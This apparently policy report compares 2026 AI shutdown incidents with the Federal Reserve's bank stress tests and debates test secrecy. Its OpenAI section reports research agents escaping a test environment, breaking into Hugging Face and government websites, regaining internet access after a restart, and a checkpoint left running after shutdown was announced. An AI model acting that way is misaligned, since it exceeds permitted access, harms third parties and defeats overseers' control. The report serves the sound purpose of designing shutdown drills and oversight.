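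Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., three hours and 29 minutes after the written order arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the notice. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that Amazon Web Services told its customers at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. These are the times of the announcements, and the models may have stopped responding earlier or later.

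Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether the June call or the letter counts as the order. The 90 minutes had probably run out before the letter arrived. But hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5, and a company needs to know that an order is genuine and what it covers before it cuts them all off. Officials and developers could agree in advance who may give such an order by telephone and how the company should check it, but the June call suggests that they had not done so.

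News of the suspension took longer to reach some customers. Netlify, which passes its own customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that Fable 5 requests were failing, more than seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Notion, which makes workplace software, handled the change more smoothly. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that it switched customers' agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. A shutdown exercise should test this kind of fallback, because it worked only as long as the order did not cover Opus 4.8.

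Some independent confirmation also came from thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, which reported the results of requests sent every five minutes to Anthropic's API and to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Such checks can show that the public has lost access, but they can't detect a model running inside the company.

Service returned in stages. In late June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Notion's interruption lasted almost 19 days. Most of that time was due to negotiations with the government, so the length of the interruption is a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic could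 restart a model.

The June block, which came late on a Friday with little warning, is the best public evidence that a frontier developer can withdraw a model from customers worldwide within hours. But the government made the decision, and Anthropic objected, arguing that a narrow way around the model's safeguards did not justify a recall. The event therefore shows how Anthropic carries out an order it disagrees with, but not whether it would notice a dangerous fault in its own model or choose to give up the model's revenue.

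### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which drove most of the activity, was a research model OpenAI had never planned to release. The incident was one of the reasons for the AI Kill Switch Act.

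OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to a particular security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after another alert, responders took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders of that response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, and the security tests resumed on July 7.

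The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, with help from its own AI tools, and announced it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

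OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Responders began stopping the security tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The next day they found evidence linking the agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21. In that announcement (OpenAI, 2026) and its later updates, the company mentions contacts with Hugging Face, the supplier of the software involved, the owners of other affected services and a safety committee of OpenAI's board, but does not mention a regulator.

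Stopping the research model took much longer than stopping the tests. By July 23 staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work involving the model's family had ended, but OpenAI says all training and inference for the model itself ended on July 25. On July 28 it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day staff found and shut down another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family that had been receiving a small amount of traffic. The announcement may have been accurate about the main model, but an examiner who relied on it would have missed the checkpoint that was still running.

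OpenAI has since changed its procedures. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. The 30-minute rule would suit a drill well because it already sets a time limit.

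OpenAI also argues that better monitoring would have prevented the breach. Its current software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used knowledge of the incident to improve the software, so the estimate may overstate how well it would detect a different problem.

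OpenAI's research was slow to return to normal. Forlini (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the company had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and in late September it paused training of its most advanced models after finding more unexpected behaviour by its agents.

### Which steps were slow?

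The table gives the intervals for the three events. For the Anthropic block, the interval to the first action starts at the written order because the time of the telephone call is unknown.

| Interval | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | OpenAI research model, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to detection | Unknown from testers' first doubts; about 2 days from full release | Unknown | About 8 weeks |
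| Detection to decision | Unknown, but within a day for the first fix | Unknown | Unknown, but less than 5 h 34 min |
| Detection or order to first action | Less than a day | Unknown; 3 h 29 min to the public notice | 5 h 34 min |
| First action to complete withdrawal | About 2 days, including a rollback of about 24 h | Unknown | 10 days, to the last known checkpoint |
| Complete withdrawal to outside confirmation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
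| Withdrawal to restored service | No gap; the earlier version took over | 18 to 19 days | Unknown; some research was resuming by August 26 |

In both OpenAI cases, people had doubts well before the company recognised a serious problem. Ordinary technical faults are easier to recognise. When several Claude models began returning errors on June 23, 2026, Anthropic went from investigating to identifying the cause in six minutes, according to times reported by The Next Web (2026). A sycophantic model returns no errors, and an agent breaking the rules may look busy and productive. A company's record with outages therefore does little to predict how fast it would notice a dangerous model.

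The June 27 alert shows that detection is not enough either. The monitoring tool worked, and staff correctly identified the test causing the activity, but they decided to let it continue. A faster shutdown command would have made no difference. An exercise could recreate this decision by giving staff an ambiguous alert and seeing whether they stop a valuable experiment.

The restart on July 7 was another weak point. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents regained internet access the day after testing resumed. An exercise that ends when the model is shut down would not reveal this kind of mistake, so the examiner would also need to ask what evidence the company requires before a restart.

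All three of OpenAI's 2026 alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't blamed weekend staffing for its delays. But Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, and a drill held on a weekday morning would not test that change.

### Did any event test a full shutdown?

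None of the three events is known to have included a full shutdown of a public model, meaning one that also ends use by the developer's own staff. ChatGPT kept running throughout the GPT-4o rollback. The June block came closer, since it covered Anthropic's own products and at least one cloud partner, but Anthropic announced only that it was removing customers' access. The order did not prohibit use by Anthropic's American employees, and the company did not say in its statement whether they continued to run the models.

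In July OpenAI set out to end all training and inference for one model. That model had no customers, so nobody had to move a hospital or bank to a fallback or ask a cloud company to cut off its own users. OpenAI's account does not list GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, among the shutdowns, and the company reported no effect on the availability of its products.

OpenAI's timeline also lists no attempt by the agents to prevent responders from stopping them. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the ten-day delay in finding the last checkpoint came from incomplete records or an incomplete search. A model trying to hide copies of itself would presumably take longer to remove.

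### Why incidents cannot replace exercises

Three events at two companies are a small sample, and none of them shows whether Google, Meta or xAI could do the same. Regulators could learn more from further incidents, but those would also bring more harm. Even a well-documented incident goes out of date as evidence, because companies change their systems and procedures in response. OpenAI's delay of five and a half hours on July 19, for example, happened before it introduced the 30-minute rule. Without a drill, outsiders can learn whether staff follow that rule only after the next severe alert, and only if OpenAI publishes the times.

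An incident also tests only the steps that happen to be necessary. Anthropic's staff did not have to detect the problem in June, and OpenAI's staff did not have to move any customers in July. Combining the best parts of the two responses would be misleading because the companies have different systems. A regulator can't infer from Anthropic's withdrawal of a popular model within hours that OpenAI could do the same, or from OpenAI's response that Anthropic could find every internal copy.

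The most serious limitation is that companies decide what to publish and when. OpenAI's first announcement about GPT-4o explained the problem but gave no timeline. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published three days later, and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Most of the GPT-4o times in the table come from the second announcement, which OpenAI had no evident obligation to write.

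The account of the July incident changed more. OpenAI's first announcement did not mention the warnings in May and June. The warnings became widely known on August 26, when the company published its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared. That day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what the company still had not disclosed. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. But Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of that investigation even more alarming than its findings.

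According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Australia's prime minister revealed on September 24 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website 98 days earlier, on June 18. The next day, OpenAI disclosed unexpected visits by its agents to US government websites, and the research group Transluce reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack another one, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Undisclosed incidents provide no public evidence of how companies respond, so the public record may favour either companies that respond well or those that disclose little.

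Selective disclosure also affects measured response times, because a company can choose the starting point. OpenAI's response in July took five and a half hours measured from the alert of July 19, about three weeks from the alert of June 27, and about eight weeks from the observations in late May. All three figures are defensible. In an exercise, the examiner sets the starting point before anyone knows how well the company will do.

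## How the US bank stress test works and how banks adapt to it

Every year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests how the country's largest banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. The Fed sets the start date, designs the recession, calculates each bank's losses and uses the result to set a legal requirement. It has run such tests since 2009, long enough for researchers to study how banks change when they know a test is coming.

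### The 2009 test

By early 2009, after heavy losses on mortgages, many investors no longer believed what large banks reported about their financial health. The stress test began as a one-off attempt to restore faith in the banking system, according to American Banker. Supervisors tested the 19 largest banks against the same hypothetical deeper recession and published each bank's results in May. They projected that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in that scenario. Nine banks had enough capital, and the other ten needed about $75 billion more in total. All but one of those ten raised enough from private investors.

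The results were believable partly because they showed that more than half the banks were short of capital. Supervisors also published projected losses by type of loan, so analysts could compare them with their own estimates. The Treasury's promise of capital to any of the banks that couldn't raise enough privately mattered at least as much, because it let supervisors announce a shortfall without setting off the bank's collapse. Without that promise, they would have had a strong reason to find that every bank had enough capital. The promise also makes it hard to tell how much the test itself achieved, because the government's willingness to pay may have reassured investors more than the calculations did.

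A regulator that found an AI developer unable to shut down its model would also need a remedy ready, such as a cloud partner that could cut the model off.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a permanent duty of the Fed. Annual tests began in 2011 (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015, *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*). In the early years the Fed used them to decide whether banks could pay planned dividends and buy back shares. In March 2014 it rejected the plans of five banks, including Citigroup. Since 2020 the Fed has used each bank's result directly in setting that bank's capital requirement.

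### From a bank's loans to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits the bank has kept. Capital absorbs losses because the bank doesn't have to repay it. The Fed's test focuses on common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is roughly shareholders' equity.

Regulators compare this capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as 0% for US Treasury bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. A bank with $100 million of each has $300 million of assets but $150 million of risk-weighted assets. If it has $15 million of capital, its capital ratio is 10%.

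The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how the Fed turns a bank's records into a requirement. First, the bank submits detailed data on its loans and securities as of a single date, which was December 31, 2025 for the 2026 test. The Fed checks the data and asks for corrections. If the data on a portfolio are still too poor to use, the Fed assigns the portfolio a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of the rates it projects for other banks. An examiner could treat gaps in an AI developer's shutdown logs the same way, by assuming the longest plausible shutdown time.

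The Fed then writes the recession as paths for 28 economic variables. It chooses the path of unemployment first and fits other measures of economic activity to it. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and the Fed counts the resulting losses in the first quarter of the scenario.

The Fed then calculates losses and revenue with 21 models of its own, whereas European supervisors start from the banks' models. For most types of loan, it estimates the loss in each quarter by multiplying three numbers:

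loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost in a default × balance owed at default

If borrowers who owe 2% of a $10 billion loan portfolio default in one quarter, and the bank fails to recover 40% of what they owe, it loses $80 million. A deeper recession raises the default rate because more borrowers lose their income. It often raises the unrecovered share too, because the houses or offices securing the loans are worth less.

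The Fed estimates these relationships largely from past data, so the test carries model risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotel vacancies rose above any level in those data, and the Fed had to adjust its calculations to get sensible loss estimates for property loans. Hirtle and Lehnert, two Fed economists, argue that much depends on the philosophy behind such modelling decisions, which has received less attention than scenario design.

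The Fed uses its loss and revenue estimates to project each bank's capital ratio over nine quarters. It assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same size. Otherwise a bank could "shrink to health" by cutting its lending, which would make the recession worse for everyone else.

The last step sets the stress capital buffer, the capital a bank must hold above the 4.5% minimum because of its test result. The buffer equals the fall from the starting capital ratio to the lowest projected one, plus four quarters of planned dividends. It is at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that drops below the minimum plus its buffer can stay open, but it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

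### A worked example

The table shows an imaginary bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls from 12.0% to 8.8%, and it plans dividends worth 0.4% of those assets.

| Item | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 12.0% | $60 billion |
| Lowest projected capital | 8.8% | $44 billion |
| Projected fall | 3.2% | $16 billion |
| Four quarters of planned dividends | 0.4% | $2 billion |
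| Stress capital buffer (fall plus dividends) | 3.6% | $18 billion |
| Fixed minimum | 4.5% | $22.5 billion |
| Total requirement | 8.1% | $40.5 billion |

The fall and the dividends add up to 3.6%, which is above the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer is 3.6%. If they had added up to only 2.1%, the buffer would have been 2.5%.

The eight largest and most interconnected US banks must also meet a surcharge. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists a total of 11.4% for Goldman Sachs, made up of the 4.5% minimum, a 3.4% buffer and a 3.5% surcharge. Wells Fargo, PNC and Truist have buffers at the 2.5% floor. A bank at the floor gains nothing from a slightly better result, so it has less incentive than Goldman Sachs to optimize to the test.

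On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years, starting in 2028 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If the imaginary bank's projected fall had been 2.0 points the year before, the average would be 2.6 points and the buffer would be 3.0% instead of 3.6%. The Fed expects the changes to make requirements about half as volatile from year to year, according to Bao (2026) in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

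In its note, the Levy Institute points out that when risk is rising, averaging delays the increase in capital that should cover it. If a bank makes itself look better for a single test, averaging would spread the reward over two years without reducing it.

The Fed also proposed in 2025 to count dividends from later quarters of the projection, to match the year in which the buffer applies. The formula would still count four quarters of dividends.

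### The 2026 results

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, share prices fell by 58%, commercial property prices by 39% and house prices by 30%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of about $708 billion at the 32 banks in the test. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and then recovered to 12.7%. Every bank stayed above the minimum.

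The results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Fed had voted in February to freeze the buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. *DFAST 2026*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that 23 of the 30 banks with an earlier result had a smaller fall in capital this time. Without the freeze, 16 banks might have had their requirements cut.

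The combined fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than the falls of 1.8 points in 2025 and 2.8 points in 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* offer little evidence that this was because banks had become safer or had learned to do better in the test. Compared with 2025, higher loan losses made the fall 0.2 points larger, and smaller gains on securities added another 0.2. Higher projected interest income reduced it by 0.5, and other items by 0.1. The group of banks was also different, since only 22 took part in 2025.

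Much of that extra interest income came from loan growth and from higher interest rates in the scenario. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the Fed's method captures the benefit of high rates for banks but not their full cost. High rates also reduce the market value of bonds and fixed-rate loans banks already own, and some of those losses don't count against capital until the bank sells. The Fed's scenarios also have interest rates falling as unemployment rises, so they don't test a recession in which rates stay high, perhaps because an energy shock keeps inflation up. A bank can therefore get a better result while becoming more exposed to a danger the Fed left out, even if nobody at the bank has tried to influence the test.

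### Safer banks or better results?

The best evidence of real improvement is the increase in banks' capital. By the Federal Reserve's count, the tested banks have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion of common equity. This capital can absorb losses in any recession, including one very unlike the test scenario.

It is less clear how much of the increase is due to the stress test. The study *Bank Stress Testing* compared large trading banks with other banks. The trading banks submitted more cautious capital plans but still failed more often, and they raised their capital ratios relative to the others after the tests began. The study concludes that the tests forced these banks to rebuild their capital. But in those years the Fed also introduced a higher general capital minimum and the surcharge for the largest banks, which would also have pushed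 the trading banks to raise their capital ratios.

Investors did not clearly treat the largest banks as safer, either. The equity beta of the six largest, which measures how strongly their share prices move with the market, was 1.23 in 2015, slightly above its pre-crisis value of 1.18. The extra capital may still have helped, because the earlier figure was too low if investors before 2008 underestimated the banks' risks or counted on a government rescue.

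#### Dividends and buybacks

Tested banks also cut dividends significantly more than untested US banks, according to a summary by Sahin (2020) of *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020). A bank that pays out less keeps more capital, which reduces its risk for as long as the cut lasts. If the bank makes up the difference after the test, it has only delayed the payment. The tested banks were also much larger than most of the others and needed the Fed's approval for their payouts, so they may have cut dividends because of direct pressure from supervisors.

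Banks can lower their buffer more simply under the current formula. It counts planned dividends but not planned share buybacks, although both move money from the bank to its shareholders. If the imaginary bank replaced $1 billion of dividends with $1 billion of buybacks, its buffer would fall from 3.6% to 3.4%, even though it would pay out the same amount. The Fed has a reasonable case for the distinction, because banks find it easier to stop buybacks in a crisis than to cut a regular dividend, but the lower buffer is justified only if they do stop buybacks.

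Bao reported that large banks' dividends and buybacks after the 2026 test exceeded the record set in 2019. The frozen buffers gave banks unusual certainty about their capital requirements, and their revenue had improved in 2025, so the higher payouts don't show that they had held extra capital just for the test.

#### Tidying up for the test date

A bank could also improve its result by selling risky assets in December, before the day on which the Fed takes its data, and buying them back in January. Its risk during the rest of the year would stay the same.

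The Fed tries to prevent this. For the market shock, it picks a different date each year and typically announces it about two weeks afterwards, too late for traders to change their positions. For the main test, it has normally published the scenario only after the December date. An examiner could likewise ask an AI developer for its staffing and spare computing capacity on a date that has already passed.

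The 2026 test departed from this practice. The Fed published a proposed scenario on October 24, 2025, more than two months before it took the banks' data, and the final scenario was "substantially similar" to the proposed one (Federal Reserve, *Final Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test*, 2026). Banks therefore had time to get rid of the assets that the scenario's recession would hit hardest.

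The published totals show no sign that banks did this on a large scale. Their loans grew by around 10% during 2025, with growth concentrated in credit cards and business loans, and their projected loan losses rose. But annual totals could easily hide a sale that lasted a few weeks. In 2025, the Fed proposed moving the data date to September 30, before it publishes the proposed scenario each October. There is a separate dispute over whether the Fed should publish scenarios and models for comment at all.

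#### Results that banks can predict

A test gives little new information if its results are easy to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, 2015) examined four rounds of tests from 2009 onwards. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Someone who knew the 2013 losses could have predicted very accurately how each bank's 2014 losses would compare with the others'.

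A bank that can predict its result can more easily work out which changes would improve it, though the predictability doesn't show that any bank did so. American Banker explained when the paper came out that the results had become predictable partly because the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilised. If a bank makes the same kinds of loans two years running, a good test should give similar results. The worry is that the Fed was running nearly the same test each year and would miss a risk that a different recession would expose.

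Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios, and the Fed has now taken a small step in that direction. Under the September 2026 rules, banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A bank that arranges its trades to survive one shock could still do badly in the other. If a shutdown exercise always begins with the same fault in the same product, the developer can likewise prepare that one response and neglect the rest.

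#### What tested banks lend

Banks also respond by changing whom they lend to, which can bring both real improvement and new risk. Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns* summarises a study of the tests in the Journal of Banking and Finance. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares banks just above and just below a size threshold at which the rules change. These banks should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the threshold is likely to come from the rules.

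The study found that testing led banks to move out of higher-risk assets, and that their lending became more concentrated as a result. Leaving risky assets makes a bank safer if those assets are as risky as the Fed's models and the risk weights imply. If the models are wrong, the bank has just moved its risk to where the Fed measures less of it. Concentration is a danger in either case, because trouble in one kind of lending would hurt the bank more. If many banks moved into the same assets, a single shock could hit them all at once.

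The design is also limited because other rules may apply from the same size threshold, and banks near the threshold may behave differently from the largest ones. In studies that compare lending by banks with good and bad test results, a bank's later lending may reflect its general strategy more than the test, because its projected losses depend partly on risks it had already chosen to take. Its customers may also have wanted fewer loans.

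### No bank has to act

The Fed's stress test is a calculation and doesn't require banks to actually sell assets, raise capital or cancel dividends. The Fed deliberately rules out most reactions by holding the balance sheet constant. The biggest banks must also run their own stress tests, which can improve their planning but are calculations too. A bank can have enough capital on the test date without its managers having to do anything quickly or well.

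Bao reported that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements. He would have supervisors use it flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and get the banks to fix problems. Managers would then have more to do after a test, but the test would still use a hypothetical recession.

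The Fed's stress test includes operational risk, the Fed's term for losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The Fed projects these losses in dollars, as it does loan losses. A bank with a large projected loss from system failures needs more capital, but the test doesn't require it to show that it can restore its systems. A similar test at an AI developer could estimate the losses from a six-hour delay in shutting down a model, but the developer would have to time a shutdown to measure the actual delay.

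## Should the scenario and the scoring model be secret?

A regulator can hide a test's date, scenario, scoring model and results. The scoring model is the rules or calculations that turn the events of the scenario into a grade. The regulator can also hide some of these and publish others, just as a school announces the date of an exam but keeps the questions secret.

The Fed has several times changed what it keeps secret. The table draws on the Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) and Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

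| | Before October 2025 | Under the 2025 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Main data date December 31 in recent years; market shock date secret until it had passed | Main data date September 30; a wider range of possible dates for the market shock |
| Scenario | Secret until February | Draft open to public comment from mid-October; final version by February 15 |
| Scoring model | Broad description until 2018; from 2019, some equations, the key variables and results for hypothetical loan portfolios | All equations, variables and coefficients, with the reasons for each choice |
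| Results | Secret until June, then published for each bank | Still published, with more detail for each bank about its own result |

The Fed hid the scenario and most of the model from both banks and the public. It always released the scenario before the test ended, because banks needed it for their own calculations. The scenario only had to stay secret until after the data date.

### From a lawsuit to new rules

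On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on making the test more transparent, citing an "evolving legal landscape". Bao reported that industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Fed the same month to demand more transparency and a say in how it made the rules. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results.

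The Fed's board approved the proposals by six votes to one on October 24, 2025. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed them but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get the board to act. The Fed published its models and the proposed 2026 scenarios for comment. It also proposed seeking comment every year on the scenarios and on any "material" change to the models. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $1 billion of capital.

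The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) lists only five comments on the proposed scenarios. One commenter called the hypothetical recession too severe and implausible. Another could not reproduce the Fed's figures for variables such as economic growth and inflation from its published documents. None asked for a fundamentally different kind of scenario. A trade association can comment on behalf of many banks, so the five comments may represent more than five institutions, but they are still a small sample of outside opinion.

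On February 4, 2026, the Fed adopted scenarios very similar to the proposed ones and froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 to allow for comments on its models. Governor Michael Barr voted against both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) described the freeze as the stagnation he had expected from the comment process, because it left requirements at outdated levels. By Risk.net's count, however, the freeze may have denied 16 banks a cut in their buffers.

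Barr also objected that several of the Fed's changes to its models had weakened the test. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in June's test than in any other since the Fed reformed the programme in 2020. This is weak evidence for Barr's complaint, since the Fed described its models as largely unchanged and higher projected interest income explains the improvement on 2025.

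The Fed adopted its final rules on September 30, 2026, again by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. They largely follow the 2025 proposals, including yearly public comment on scenarios and material model changes. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two new provisions came from public comments. The Fed will wait until 2028 to average results over two years, so that the averages use only models on which the public has commented.

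### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy, which Daniel Tarullo made in 2016 as a Fed governor, is that full disclosure would let firms "game the system" by taking risks that the model measures badly. Leitner and Williams (2020) formalized this argument mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, so we can see what the argument depends on.

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people would bear part of any damage. Society benefits from the risky asset only if it would hold enough of its value in a crisis. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above the pass mark. If it fails, it must swap the risky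 asset for the safe one and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator publishes its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it knows it will pass, even if it also knows that the estimate is too high. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess. It buys the asset only if

chance of passing × gain from the asset > chance of failing × cost of failing

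A bad asset is more likely to fail the stress test, so secrecy discourages the bank from buying assets it privately knows to be bad. The regulator benefits from the bank's knowledge without seeing it. But if the consequences of failing are severe, the bank will also avoid good assets.

#### An example with numbers

This example has the same structure as one in the paper, but the figures are invented. A bank can put $100 into a safe asset, which always returns $100, or into a risky one, which returns $200 in normal times. There is a 20% chance of a crisis, in which a good risky asset returns $80 and a bad one returns $20. Compared with the safe asset, the bank gains $76 on average from a good risky asset and $64 from a bad one. But in a crisis, a bank with either risky asset can't pay its debts, which costs other people $350. Once that cost is included, society gains $6 on average from a good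 risky asset and loses $6 from a bad one.

Suppose half of the risky assets are good, and the regulator's model passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The model is secret, and failing costs the bank $50. If a risky asset is bad, buying it gives the bank a 20% chance of gaining $64 and an 80% chance of losing $50, so the bank chooses the safe asset instead. If the risky asset is good, the bank has an 80% chance of gaining $76 and a 20% chance of losing $50, so it buys the asset.

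The table shows society's average gain per bank. The last column is for an easier test that passes 95% of good assets and 50% of bad ones.

| Cost to the bank of failing | Model published | Model secret | Model secret, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.35 |
| $50 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $1.35 |
| $400 | $1.80 | $0 | $2.85 |

Secrecy works well for the middle bank. It makes no difference to the bank that loses only $10 by failing, which risks buying bad assets anyway. The bank that would lose $400 is so afraid of failing a secret test that it never buys a risky asset unless the regulator makes the test easier.

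#### When disclosure is better

Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because the regulator can then make the test easy enough for a cautious bank to buy good assets. The result doesn't hold if banks differ greatly and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all of them. In the example, suppose three banks in four would lose $10 by failing and the fourth would lose $400. Society's average gain would be $1.80 with a published model, $1.35 with a secret one, and about $1.73 with a secret model and the easier test. This could matter in practice, since the Fed applies the same rules to very different banks.

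Partial disclosure can be better than full secrecy or full disclosure. The regulator might tell a bank only whether its estimate for an asset is above a certain level. A bank told that the estimate is low will avoid the asset, but one told that it is high may take too much risk. The published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) found that some disclosure can be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

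In the theory, the accuracy of the regulator's estimate is fixed, which leaves out one of the main reasons to publish, that outsiders could find mistakes and so improve the estimate. The theory therefore can't settle whether the Fed should publish its models, because that also depends on how many errors outsiders would find and how many the Fed would correct.

### Barr's warnings

Barr (2025) gave ten objections to the proposals in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to buy temporary hedges, trades that would reduce losses in the test but that a bank could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks did the same, they would end up with similar assets.

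He also expected a more predictable test to change how banks manage risk. A bank that doesn't know its next result keeps some capital above the requirement in case the result is bad. If the test were more predictable, it would need less of this extra capital. Banks might also spend less on their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, so a mistake in the Fed's model would go unnoticed at every bank. The proposal called this danger a "model monoculture".

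Another objection, from Barr, was that capital requirements will gradually fall if the Fed corrects only the mistakes that banks report in their comments. Banks have good reason to complain when a model overestimates their losses and none when it underestimates them. Barr thought this had begun before any comments arrived. The proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion.

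Fed staff expected the whole package to have no material effect on capital requirements, because changes to the models of banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue models relied on the industry's estimates of some income and expenses, which would give banks a reason to be optimistic. When the Fed adopted the final rules, it asked for further comments on how to model income other than interest, so part of this dispute remains open.

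### The case for disclosure

The stress test sets a legal requirement that can cost a bank a lot of money. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, an error of 0.1 percentage points in its buffer means $500 million too much or too little capital. A bank will struggle to show an error in a calculation it can't see. Bowman complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". A board member's statement supporting the proposals (Federal Reserve, 2025) cites the staff's view that greater transparency would increase confidence that the test is fair. This argument would apply even if all the Fed's calculations were correct.

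#### Finding mistakes

Outsiders can't check the accuracy of a secret model. Kupiec wrote in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little was known about how accurate supervisors' models were, and used data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate, secret models could lead banks to misallocate resources. Publication can reveal problems, as it did in a small way when the commenter couldn't reproduce the Fed's scenario figures. Either the Fed's documents were incomplete or somebody had made a mistake, and outsiders couldn't have discovered the problem if the Fed had published nothing.

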